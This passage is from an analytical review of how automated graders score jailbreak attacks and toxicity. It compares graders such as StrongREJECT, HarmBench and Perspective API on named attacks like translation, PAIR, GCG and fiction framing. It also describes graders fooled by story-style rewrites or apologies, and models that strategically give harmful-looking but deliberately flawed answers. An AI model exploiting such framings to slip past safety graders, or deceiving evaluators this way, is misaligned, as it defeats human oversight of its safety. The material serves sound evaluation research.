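The simplest graders search a response for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. Many early jailbreak papers used this test, and many reported success rates close to 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, came to doubt such figures after trying to reproduce an earlier paper's 43% success rate against GPT-4. The attack translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When they read the full responses, they found mostly vague or incoherent text that would not have helped an attacker.

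An empty jailbreak of this kind, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives no harmful help, is a false positive. Attacks seem to produce these false positives at different rates, which could change how the attacks rank. If the rates were the same, the false positives would only shrink the gaps between attacks.

### Counting every non-refusal as a success

Souly and colleagues compared nine graders with human judgment. Five annotators rated 1,361 responses to requests disguised by 17 attacks. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken) and used the median as the reference label. They then ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by the human ratings and by each grader's scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

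| Grader | Average overstatement of harm | Rank correlation with the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| Language model asked about a category of harm (PICT) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Language model rating harmfulness (GPT-4 Judge) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Language model rating breaches of guidelines (PAIR's grader) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
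| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted with a rubric | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

(The ninth grader, OpenAI's moderation tool, understated harm and also ranked the attacks badly.)

The more these graders overstated harm, the less accurately they ranked the attacks. Errors that were equal across attacks would not change the order, so the false alarms must have affected some attacks more than others. With only 17 attacks, a correlation between about −0.48 and 0.48 could easily be chance. So the first five graders gave little or no usable information about the order, but the data don't show that any of them reliably reverses it. Souly and colleagues designed two of the three graders that did well, but this is less worrying because other researchers designed the third, the HarmBench classifier.

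They think the false alarms are uneven because attacks that suppress refusals also tend to damage the answers. They tested this with 37 attacks in two experiments. The first used Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so an attack can change its score only by changing the quality of its answers. In the second, they applied the same attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers. A refusal-phrase grader therefore makes more false alarms on the attacks that are best at preventing refusals.

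*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how far one attack can move as a result. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three graders. One searched for refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The last was Qwen3-30B, a general language model, following StrongREJECT's written rubric. These are the success rates averaged over the three models:

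| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model keeps revising the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a science-fiction frame) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (an optimised string of characters) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
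| AutoDAN (prompts bred by a genetic algorithm) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first when attacks are graded by refusal phrases but last when they are graded by the rubric, which scores it below no attack. Persuasion rises from seventh by refusal phrases to first by the rubric.

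The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack, one for each request. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked to write a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, it returned a garbled English version of that instruction. The keyword grader counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

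The trained classifier made the same mistake. It flagged 40 of these 50 responses, which the researchers had selected for it to grade. Only 19 of the 50 were not translations, so at least 21 of the 40 successes it flagged were false. Although nobody labelled the other responses, we can calculate that its precision on this attack was at most 48%.

Most of the table has no such check. Without reference labels for individual responses, a disagreement between two graders could come from an error by either one or from different definitions of success. The rubric grader may over-flag too. It was instructed to prefer the higher score when in doubt, and it counted persuasion as successful on all 50 requests to Vicuna, while the keyword grader counted only 46. The researchers had not validated Qwen3-30B as the rubric grader, and they had also used it to write the persuasion attack's requests, which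 could have helped that attack rank first. The target models are small, and two date from 2023.

The attacks also had unequal numbers of attempts. DeepInception got one response per request, translation four, persuasion five and rewriting up to 25. These differences greatly affect how the attacks compare under a single grader. Under the original settings, the rubric grader gave rewriting 64% on Vicuna and DeepInception 32%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. But unequal attempts can't explain translation's fall from first to last, because according to the paper all three graders scored the same responses.

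A grader that flags too much can also push scores so high that they no longer distinguish between methods. The researchers sent the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each and counted a request as successful if the grader flagged any of the responses. With one response per request, all three graders had given this baseline 0%. With a hundred, the refusal-phrase grader gave it 100%, the classifier 80% and the rubric grader 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, so repetition did produce some harmful responses. But under the refusal-phrase grader, no attack with the same number of attempts could score higher than the unmodified requests.

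### When people read what the grader flagged

Graders that are better than a phrase list can also put attacks in the wrong order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the small trained version of StrongREJECT, the grader that matched the human order best in the 2024 test. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and kept only the responses that this grader flagged. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses, 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless.

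The paper reports these counts as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the percentages seem to be swapped, because the counts imply 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The labelling scale supports this correction. Labellers used a five-point scale on which levels 1 and 2 meant harmless, and the paper reports that the number of responses fell with each step up the scale. The two lowest levels must then hold at least two fifths of the responses, so the harmless share can't be 22%.

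In this sample, nearly four in five flagged responses were false alarms. The labellers judged whether the model was complying and counted a response as harmful even if its instructions would have failed in practice, so a strict definition of harm doesn't explain the false alarms.

The grader did very well in 2024 but very badly here, probably in part because harmful responses were rare. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the characters of a request, up to 10,000 times, and most of the responses are refusals or irrelevant. If 0.7% of the responses are harmful, a grader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless responses will have a precision of about 22%.

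The grader's precision also differed between attacks, which reversed the ranking. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack. This correction is rough because it treats each success as resting on one flagged response. With invented figures, for instance, an attack with 90% reported success and 15% precision falls to 13.5%, while one with 50% reported success and 60% precision falls only to 30%.

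So far, the evidence that best-of-N sampling exploits graders is stronger than the evidence that attacks steered by a grader's scores do. Best-of-N keeps whichever response the grader scores as most harmful, so a long search finds responses the grader wrongly flags as well as harmful ones. GCG-REINFORCE uses a grader's scores to steer its search, which might exploit the grader as much or more. If it did, the grader's scores should rise as the search goes on while human ratings stay flat. The researchers found that human ratings did stay roughly flat, but the graders' scores showed no consistent rise. Every labelled response had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold, which may have hidden any trend.

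The "coin flip" in the title refers to the accuracy of four other graders on these same responses. The researchers balanced the data so that half the responses were harmful, and the graders were then right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on those to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Yet Mu measured 88.3% accuracy for the same classifier on another human-labelled set.

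Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the responses. They left out everything that StrongREJECT had not flagged, including nearly all the plain refusals, which any grader gets right. If 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and 100 are confusing, a grader that is always right about the refusals and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the confusing responses. The researchers instead emphasise that attacks and newer models produce text unlike the text on which developers validated their graders. That is plausible too, since accuracy did vary between attacks and models within the selected set, but the study's design can't separate the two explanations. The near-chance accuracy was measured on a hard set of responses, so it doesn't show how accurate these graders are in normal use.

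This objection applies less to the reversal, because precision concerns only flagged responses, which are the ones people read. The sample can't be used to estimate how much harm StrongREJECT missed, and an attack with many missed successes would deserve a higher score than the correction gives it.

Taking a vote among graders, as MT-JailBench does, removes false alarms that the graders raise independently, but not those they share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, many of the graders' mistakes were shared. The four graders were close to unanimous on several requests and still consistently wrong. When all the other graders misjudged a response, the remaining one did much worse than usual, with an accuracy as low as 17%.

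The researchers suggest testing on requests that are easier to grade. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that were graded most accurately raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that improvement is expected because they selected the requests by accuracy. A test of easily graded requests also leaves out the subtler forms of harm.

### Splitting the judgment into parts

A refusal-phrase grader asks whether the model refused, when the researcher wants to know whether it helped. StrongREJECT's rubric separates the two. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, and then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

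score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A response that only translates the request should score close to zero because it contains nothing specific, even though it is not a refusal in the ordinary sense.

JADES, a newer grader, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that are relevant to each, scores them separately and adds up the results. Mu compared JADES and the StrongREJECT rubric with four other graders on two human-labelled sets. Five of the six graders need an underlying language model, and Mu gave them all the same one, so any difference among those five comes from the grading procedure.

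One of the sets, the 330 responses discussed earlier, excludes explicit refusals, which makes it a good test for false alarms. Mu's accuracy and F1 figures imply these counts:

| Grader | Procedure | False alarms among 257 failures | False positive rate | Misses among 73 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | One overall verdict | 30 | 11.7% | 18 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Refusal check, then two ratings | 15 | 5.8% | 8 |
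| JADES | Weighted sub-questions | 10 | 3.9% | 6 |

The structured graders make fewer misses as well as fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold can't reduce misses, so these graders are better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. On the other set, 400 responses that include refusals, JADES again had the lowest false positive rate, at 5.8%. More than half of those responses were harmful, and JADES missed about 20 of them and raised about 11 false alarms. It therefore slightly understated the success rate on this set, after slightly overstating it on the first.

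Splitting the judgment doesn't guarantee this result. JailbreakRadar, another of the six, checks whether the response adds something beyond the prompt, whether it gives any of the requested information or shows willingness to do so, and whether it stays relevant. A response must pass all three tests, yet JailbreakRadar agreed with the human labels much less than JADES or StrongREJECT. The second test may be the reason, because a response can pass it by sounding willing. The HarmBench classifier makes a single judgment and came third on both sets. JADES and StrongREJECT both score how much usable content the response contains, and this may matter more than the number of parts.

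The 400-response set came from the developers of JADES, who may have built their own idea of success into both the grader and the data. But JADES also did best on the 330-response set, which came from the developers of a rival grader, JailMeter.

Mu's rates are averages over several attacks, so they don't show how well each grader would rank those attacks. A lower average leaves less room for uneven errors but doesn't rule them out. The 330 responses came from eight attacks. If each attack contributed about the same number and all ten of JADES's false alarms were on one attack, its false positive rate there would be around 30%.

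### Answers that only sound harmful

Both structured graders judge the text of the response, and a false answer can be specific and convincing. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that look helpful but contain subtle errors, which make them harmless in practice. These answers fooled every grader the researchers tested that reads only the model's output. They are harder to spot than empty jailbreaks in the 2024 sense, which usually come from a model confused by an attack and which a careful reader can recognize. More capable models also write more convincing false answers.

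The tendency varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, so it is a problem for ranking models as well as attacks. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and gives real help with the other 10%. A second refuses only 60%, gives plausible but useless instructions for 38%, and gives real help with 2%. A grader that reads only the text would flag 10% of the first model's responses and 40% of the second's, although the second gives an attacker a fifth as much real help. The grader would also misjudge attacks, giving one that mostly draws out useless instructions the same credit as one that draws out working ones.

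Human labels might not expose the error. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance as harmful whether or not the instructions would work, so they would also give the second model 40%, and comparing the grader with their labels would show no error. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful a response is to an attacker, and by that standard the 38% are false positives. Both definitions have uses. A researcher estimating the risk of misuse needs to know whether the instructions work, while one studying whether safety training holds may care more that the model stopped refusing. A model that deceives its users is a separate concern.

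Panfilov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell the false answers from the real ones. The probes reliably detected the deceptive answers, including on data where the researchers could check whether an answer was correct. But using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models.

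## What happens to rankings when the grader misses real harm?

Gao's three prompted language models caught only 6% to 65% of harmful responses. Misses like these can still leave methods in the right order if they affect every method equally. But *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gives detailed evidence that some graders miss far more of the harm from some attacks than from others.

Bin Safi rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in nine published attack styles, such as setting the request in a story or asking how people did something in the past. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each answered all 900 prompts. Eight graders with the same instructions sorted the same answers into four classes: "refuse", "evasive" (no refusal, but no usable harmful detail), "comply" and "gibberish". Only "comply" counts as a successful attack. Bin Safi compared the other seven graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash,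 but did not treat its labels as the truth.

| Grader | "Comply", Qwen2.5-7B answers | "Comply", Gemma-3-12B answers | Agreement with the reference grader on the Gemma-3-12B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | |
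| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 87.3% |

One grader gives the Qwen2.5-7B answers a success rate 25 times as high as another does. The graders differ much less about refusals, classifying 38% to 61% of the same answers as non-refusals.

### High agreement without finding any harm

Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of the 900 Gemma-3-12B answers "comply", yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them. Agreement could be this high because the reference grader labelled 644 of the answers refusals, so a program that always printed "refuse" would have reached 71.6%. The reference grader labelled only 128 answers "comply", and getting all of those wrong lowers agreement by just 14.2 points.

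Agreement is also a poor guide to which way a grader errs. Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the reference grader almost equally often, but the success rate was 5.7% under one and 19.9% under the other. Their values for Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, were also close (0.64 and 0.67).

Counting the labels is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B gave the Qwen2.5-7B answers 330 "evasive" labels and 9 "comply" labels, which is reason enough to read some of the "evasive" ones. Bin Safi also proposes a rule for when several graders have read the same answers. For each class, the rule leaves out graders that agree with the reference no more often than a program that always printed the most common label, then takes the second-highest count among the rest. If that count covers at least 10% of the answers, the rule flags any grader that used the class at most a third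 as often. On both sets it flagged the three smallest graders, and only for "comply".

The rule needs no human labels, but it doesn't show which grader is right, since a low count may only mean that the others over-flag. It also stops working when harm is rare, as it is when a defence works well. In another set of 900 answers, from the small model Phi-4-mini, no grader labelled more than 8.6% "comply", so the rule flagged no grader. Yet the three smallest graders recognised only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 answers that the reference grader called compliant.

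### Misses that depend on the attack

The small graders seldom mistook a compliant answer for a refusal. Of the 152 Qwen2.5-7B answers that the reference grader labelled "comply", Gemma-2-9B labelled 137 "evasive" and one "refuse". Bin Safi attributes the "evasive" labels to the grading instructions, which describe evasion partly by its style, as deflecting into fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers. Some attacks produce harmful answers in those styles, and a small model that has to reply with one word may judge by style. This explanation fits the results, but Bin Safi did not test it by changing the instructions.

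The small graders' misses fall mostly on attacks that disguise the answer, as we would expect if the explanation is right. The table shows how many of the reference grader's successes each small grader also counted. "Demonstrations" are attacks that place examples of compliant answers before the request.

| Attack style and target model | Successes by the reference grader | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
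|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, Qwen2.5-7B | 45 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Fiction, Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Past tense, Gemma-3-12B | 63 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fiction, Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations, Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Each style has 100 prompts per target model, so the counts are also percentages. According to the reference grader, the past-tense attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B more than four times as often as demonstrations did. Gemma-2-9B's grades reverse that order. It labelled only one answer "comply" that the reference grader had not, so it scores the past-tense attack at most 1% and demonstrations at least 4%. Its grades also reverse the order on the Gemma-3-12B answers, where the past-tense attack scores at most 3%.

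Qwen3-8B, a less extreme case, caught 44% of the past-tense successes and 80% of the demonstration successes against Qwen2.5-7B, and 32% and 65% against Gemma-3-12B. It was about twice as likely to catch a demonstration success as a past-tense one, but the past-tense attack succeeded more than three times as often, so that attack still ranked higher. With the same difference in sensitivity, two attacks whose success rates differed by less than a factor of two could have swapped ranks. Llama-3.1-8B gave all nine attacks on Gemma-3-12B a score of zero.

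A larger grader can have the same weakness. Llama-3.3-70B recognised 40 of the 45 past-tense successes against Qwen2.5-7B but only 2 of the 26 fictional ones. Small models don't always under-flag, either. ALLaM-2-7B, which Bin Safi tested separately, labelled 48% of the Qwen2.5-7B answers "comply". The study covers only general models choosing among four classes, so it doesn't show how trained safety classifiers or yes-or-no graders would behave.

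### Which target model is safer?

All eight graders gave Gemma-3-12B a lower success rate than Qwen2.5-7B, ranking it as the safer model. Human readers did not confirm this ranking. Bin Safi had four volunteers read samples of the answers and judge whether the model had given the person what they asked for. When reweighted to represent all 900 answers, their labels gave success rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 22.0% to 32.2%) and 28.2% for Gemma-3-12B (18.8% to 40.8%).

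The human samples are too small to establish an order, although the order they give is the opposite of the graders'. The volunteers rated 99 and 89 answers, but because the weights are very uneven, the effective sample sizes are only 59 and 33. At most 18 of the Gemma-3-12B answers they read came from the 644 that the reference grader had called refusals, so changing the label on any one of those 18 or fewer answers would move the estimate by about four points. Sampling alone can reverse a gap of this size. Qwen3-8B's estimate for Gemma-3-12B was the lower of the two on the full sets (5.7% against 7.1%) but the higher on the reweighted samples (6.9% against 6.1%).

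The samples are more informative about the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its figures for the same answers were 16.5% and 14.9%, little more than half the human figures. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the volunteers counted an answer even if it was brief or common knowledge, while the graders had to look for specific, actionable content. But the volunteers' labels suggest that the reference grader also undercounts, so the sensitivities calculated from its labels may be wrong too.

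In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the GCG attack on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with 520 requests each, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses. By these labels, the attack succeeded 22 times (4.2%) on Llama-2 and 26 times (5.0%) on Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier's rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which make Llama-3 look less than half as vulnerable as Llama-2.

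The reported figures imply that the classifier caught 17 of the 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. It also raised six false alarms, all on Llama-2, but even without them it would have reversed the order of the two models by counting more successes on Llama-2. The same classifier over-flagged in Gao's test, so a grader that over-flags on one set of responses can miss most of the harm on another.

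The human labels show no reliable difference between the two Llama models, so the classifier may have produced a spurious difference rather than reversed a real one. The difference in the classifier's results was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because there was only one annotator, some of the classifier's apparent misses may also be disagreements about when fake news is harmful.

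### A defence that only changes the tone

In the studies so far, the style of an answer varied along with its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels on 99% to 100% of the responses, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were.

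The graders' verdicts changed much more. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. The miss rate of ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. Putting the responses into bullet points changed little. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one accounts for two percentage points, but the HarmBench classifier's increase still amounts to 12 extra misses.

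These error rates show how a worthless defence could appear to work. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of a set of requests. One developer adds an instruction that makes it write like a storyteller, which leaves the harm rate at 30%. Another adds a real defence that cuts the rate to 20% and leaves the style alone. If the graders made errors at the rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, they would report:

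| | No defence | Story style only | Real defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| HarmBench classifier | 41.8% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 22.0% | 11.8% | 18.0% |
| WildGuard | 37.8% | 30.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.2% | 42.0% | 28.8% |

By the HarmBench classifier's scores, the story style prevents almost a third of the harm and ranks above the real defence. The real defence would have to bring the true harm rate below about 11% to rank higher. ShieldGemma's scores also wrongly put the story style ahead, WildGuard's put the two defences almost level, and Llama Guard 3's show the story style making the model worse. A little under half of the apparent improvement on the HarmBench classifier comes from fewer false alarms, because it flagged fewer harmless stories as well as fewer harmful ones.

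An apology can also skew a grader's verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. In one test the responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, so the correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 97% of all pairs. Command R favored the version without the apology by a margin of 49%, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference.

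The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses still raised its win rate by up to 15 points, and by more than 10 points with five of the 11 graders, which could decide a close contest. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to the apology. A jury of three graders, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions, did better than most single graders but was still swayed. These models are all from 2024 or earlier.

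Newer evidence suggests that changes of tone don't fool most graders. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested fixed strings placed before or after a response and found that most graders resisted most of them. It separates strings that add only commentary, such as a disclaimer or a moralising close, from those that add a claim, such as a token refusal before an unchanged harmful answer. By that division, the apology used by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant adds a claim, since it says that the chatbot won't respond. Educational framing may be a more common problem in ordinary use. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), it accounted for 63 of a grader's 76 misses. (That grader missed about half of the harm and still overstated the total, because it also raised 233 false alarms.)

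This can happen without anyone trying to mislead the grader. Text written to deceive a grader can do more damage. Eiras and colleagues found that such text led some graders to pass every harmful response.

### False assurance and false alarms

Misses are especially dangerous when a safety claim depends on an attack falling short of a threshold. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal in a subject if their grader marked it successful on at least 75% of that subject's requests. The grader's miss rate in biology was one third. If that rate applied to every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal.

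Random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every subject except biology. This may reflect real protection, since developers have put particular effort into preventing biological misuse. The miss rate also can't be the same for every attack, because the grader detected ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the miss rate is high enough that biology safeguards could look stronger than they are.

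Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models. The grader did miss similar shares of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). But nobody can calculate its miss rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two models that looked safest in that check, because the final human labels contained no successful attacks on either. The labellers had first found five on GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed, but withdrew them after a blind second reading.

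For those two models, the human reading is better evidence of safety than the grader's score. The team read 100 randomly chosen attempts on each model and found no successes, which makes a true rate above about 4% unlikely. Reading a few responses that the grader passed can also show that the grader is badly wrong. If 14% of the Gemma-3-12B answers were harmful, as the reference grader's labels suggest, a random sample of 20 would include at least one harmful answer 95% of the time. Without such a check, nobody has a reason to look further when the grader finds zero successes.

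False alarms are easier to discover than missed harm, because a developer whose defence scores badly can read the flagged responses. If nobody reads them, false alarms can still discredit a sound defence. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses that the annotator had judged harmless. Of these, 32 contained stock refusal phrases, and most were replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. Such a tool would penalise a defence that made a model name the danger when it refused.

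When a grader over-flags harm, the measured benefit of a defence is conservative if the false alarms are spread evenly or fall mostly on the defended model, but exaggerated if they fall mostly on the undefended model. Researchers sometimes regard over-flagging as the cautious error. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, checked its grader, Llama Guard 3, against two human raters on 97 responses, found five false alarms and no misses, and therefore calls its measured benefits from a defence conservative.

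Which error matters more depends on the decision. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, a miss can let a dangerous model through, while a false alarm usually causes delay and further testing. When the developer is choosing between two defences and will deploy one regardless, either false alarms on the better defence or misses on the worse one can lead it to choose the worse one.

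## What have audits of toxicity classifiers shown?

Toxicity classifiers are automatic graders for rude or abusive language. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. These papers use toxicity as a stand-in for harm, although an ordinary insult is toxic and polite instructions for building a bomb are not.

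### From continuations to a score

Detoxification methods try to stop a language model from producing toxic text. The usual way to compare them comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening 25 times, and Perspective gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then report one or more of these figures:

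- **Probability of toxicity** is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.
- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings.
- **Toxic fraction** is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5.

Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which the classifier flags at least one of 25 continuations as toxic, so false alarms accumulate as they do with repeated attacks. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of continuations, independently of one another, a model that never writes anything toxic would score 22%.

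Researchers still use these measures. *UniDetox* (2025) keeps the 25 continuations and the 0.5 threshold but scores the continuations mainly with Detoxify, an open classifier. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses Perspective. Its reported figures include the highest score in the whole test set, which one false alarm can determine.

According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. It would therefore miss any abuse that came later in a long answer.

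### Mostly false alarms, mostly the right order

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how well these scores match human judgment. They started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three methods. One removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. Another sampled up to four continuations and kept one that a separate classifier rated as harmless. The third, PPLM, steers the model's internal activity away from toxic text as it writes. These are some of the results for probability of toxicity:

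| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 17% | 41% |
| Filter on outputs | 5% | 31% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% |

The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each model. At least three of the 49 annotators read each continuation and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the opening. High scores were rare after detoxification, so they included more high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to compensate.

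After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective rated as very likely toxic (above 0.75) were false positives. The share of false positives rose with the strength of the method and with the number of methods combined.

Falling harm rates can explain this even if the classifier is as accurate as before, because precision drops as harm gets rarer. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, cutting the toxic share of outputs from 10% to 0.5% would lower precision from 90% to 29%. When the openings were non-toxic, Perspective gave scores above 0.5 to at most about 1% of continuations from each of the three methods, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of the harmless ones.

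The scores are also easy to misread because their meaning depends on how common toxic text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic. If the score is read as a probability, a text from such data that scores 0.75 has a 75% chance of being toxic. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, and they otherwise resemble Jigsaw's data, an output with the same score has about a 3% chance of being toxic.

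But the methods that lowered the average Perspective score also lowered the average human rating, and the order of the methods was largely the same on both measures. This is compatible with the false positives, because errors that are equal across methods preserve the expected order even when every score is wrong.

The human ratings are less useful for ranking the strongest methods. Five of the combinations that Welbl and colleagues tested scored between 1% and 3% on non-toxic openings, and 300 rated continuations for each would hardly be enough to tell them apart. The researchers doubted that lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

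A more recent study found both patterns in the same data. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, altered a model's weights so that it would refuse particular attacks, and compared two ways of doing this, FT-M and DINM. Their grader was a prompted language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two annotators also labelled the responses of one target model, Qwen2-7B. Out of 100 English responses, these were labelled unsafe:

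| | By the grader | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 88 |
| After FT-M | 31 | 29 |
| After DINM | 7 | 3 |

The grader ranked the methods correctly both here and in the Chinese tests. It understated harm before editing and overstated it afterwards. The reported 96% agreement implies that all 84 of its flags before editing were right, but only three of its seven flags after DINM were.

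Dong and colleagues also found that editing could break a model, which then answered an attack by repeating one word ("Car. Car. Car."). A grader that labels this output harmless is correct. The method's low harm rate is then accurate, and better labels would not change the ranking, but the rate is low because the model no longer works. The human check used the target model that degenerated least, so it provides little evidence about the others.

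### Identity terms and dialects

The false positives in the study by Welbl and colleagues tended to involve words for identity groups. When they trained the model on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw's own early tests had already found that sentences like "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The cause is that words for identity groups appear often in abusive comments, and a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

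Such errors can distort a ranking if one method makes a model mention these groups less often than another does. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, particularly text about female actors and marginalised ethnic groups. A method could therefore improve its score partly by making the model avoid a subject, though the study doesn't show how much this contributed to any method's improvement.

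They also gave the model tweets to continue, some in African American English and some in a dialect associated with white Americans. Without detoxification, the probability of toxicity was 72% for African American English and 59% for the other dialect. After the strictest filtering, it was 22% and 14%. Human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after.

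Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning about automatic scores, but the human test was too small to show that the scores were wrong. If every continuation in a group had the same risk, the 72% and 59% would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations. The raters read only 100 continuations per group, and the standard errors of the averages were 0.02 to 0.04, so they could easily have missed a gap of 1.5 points.

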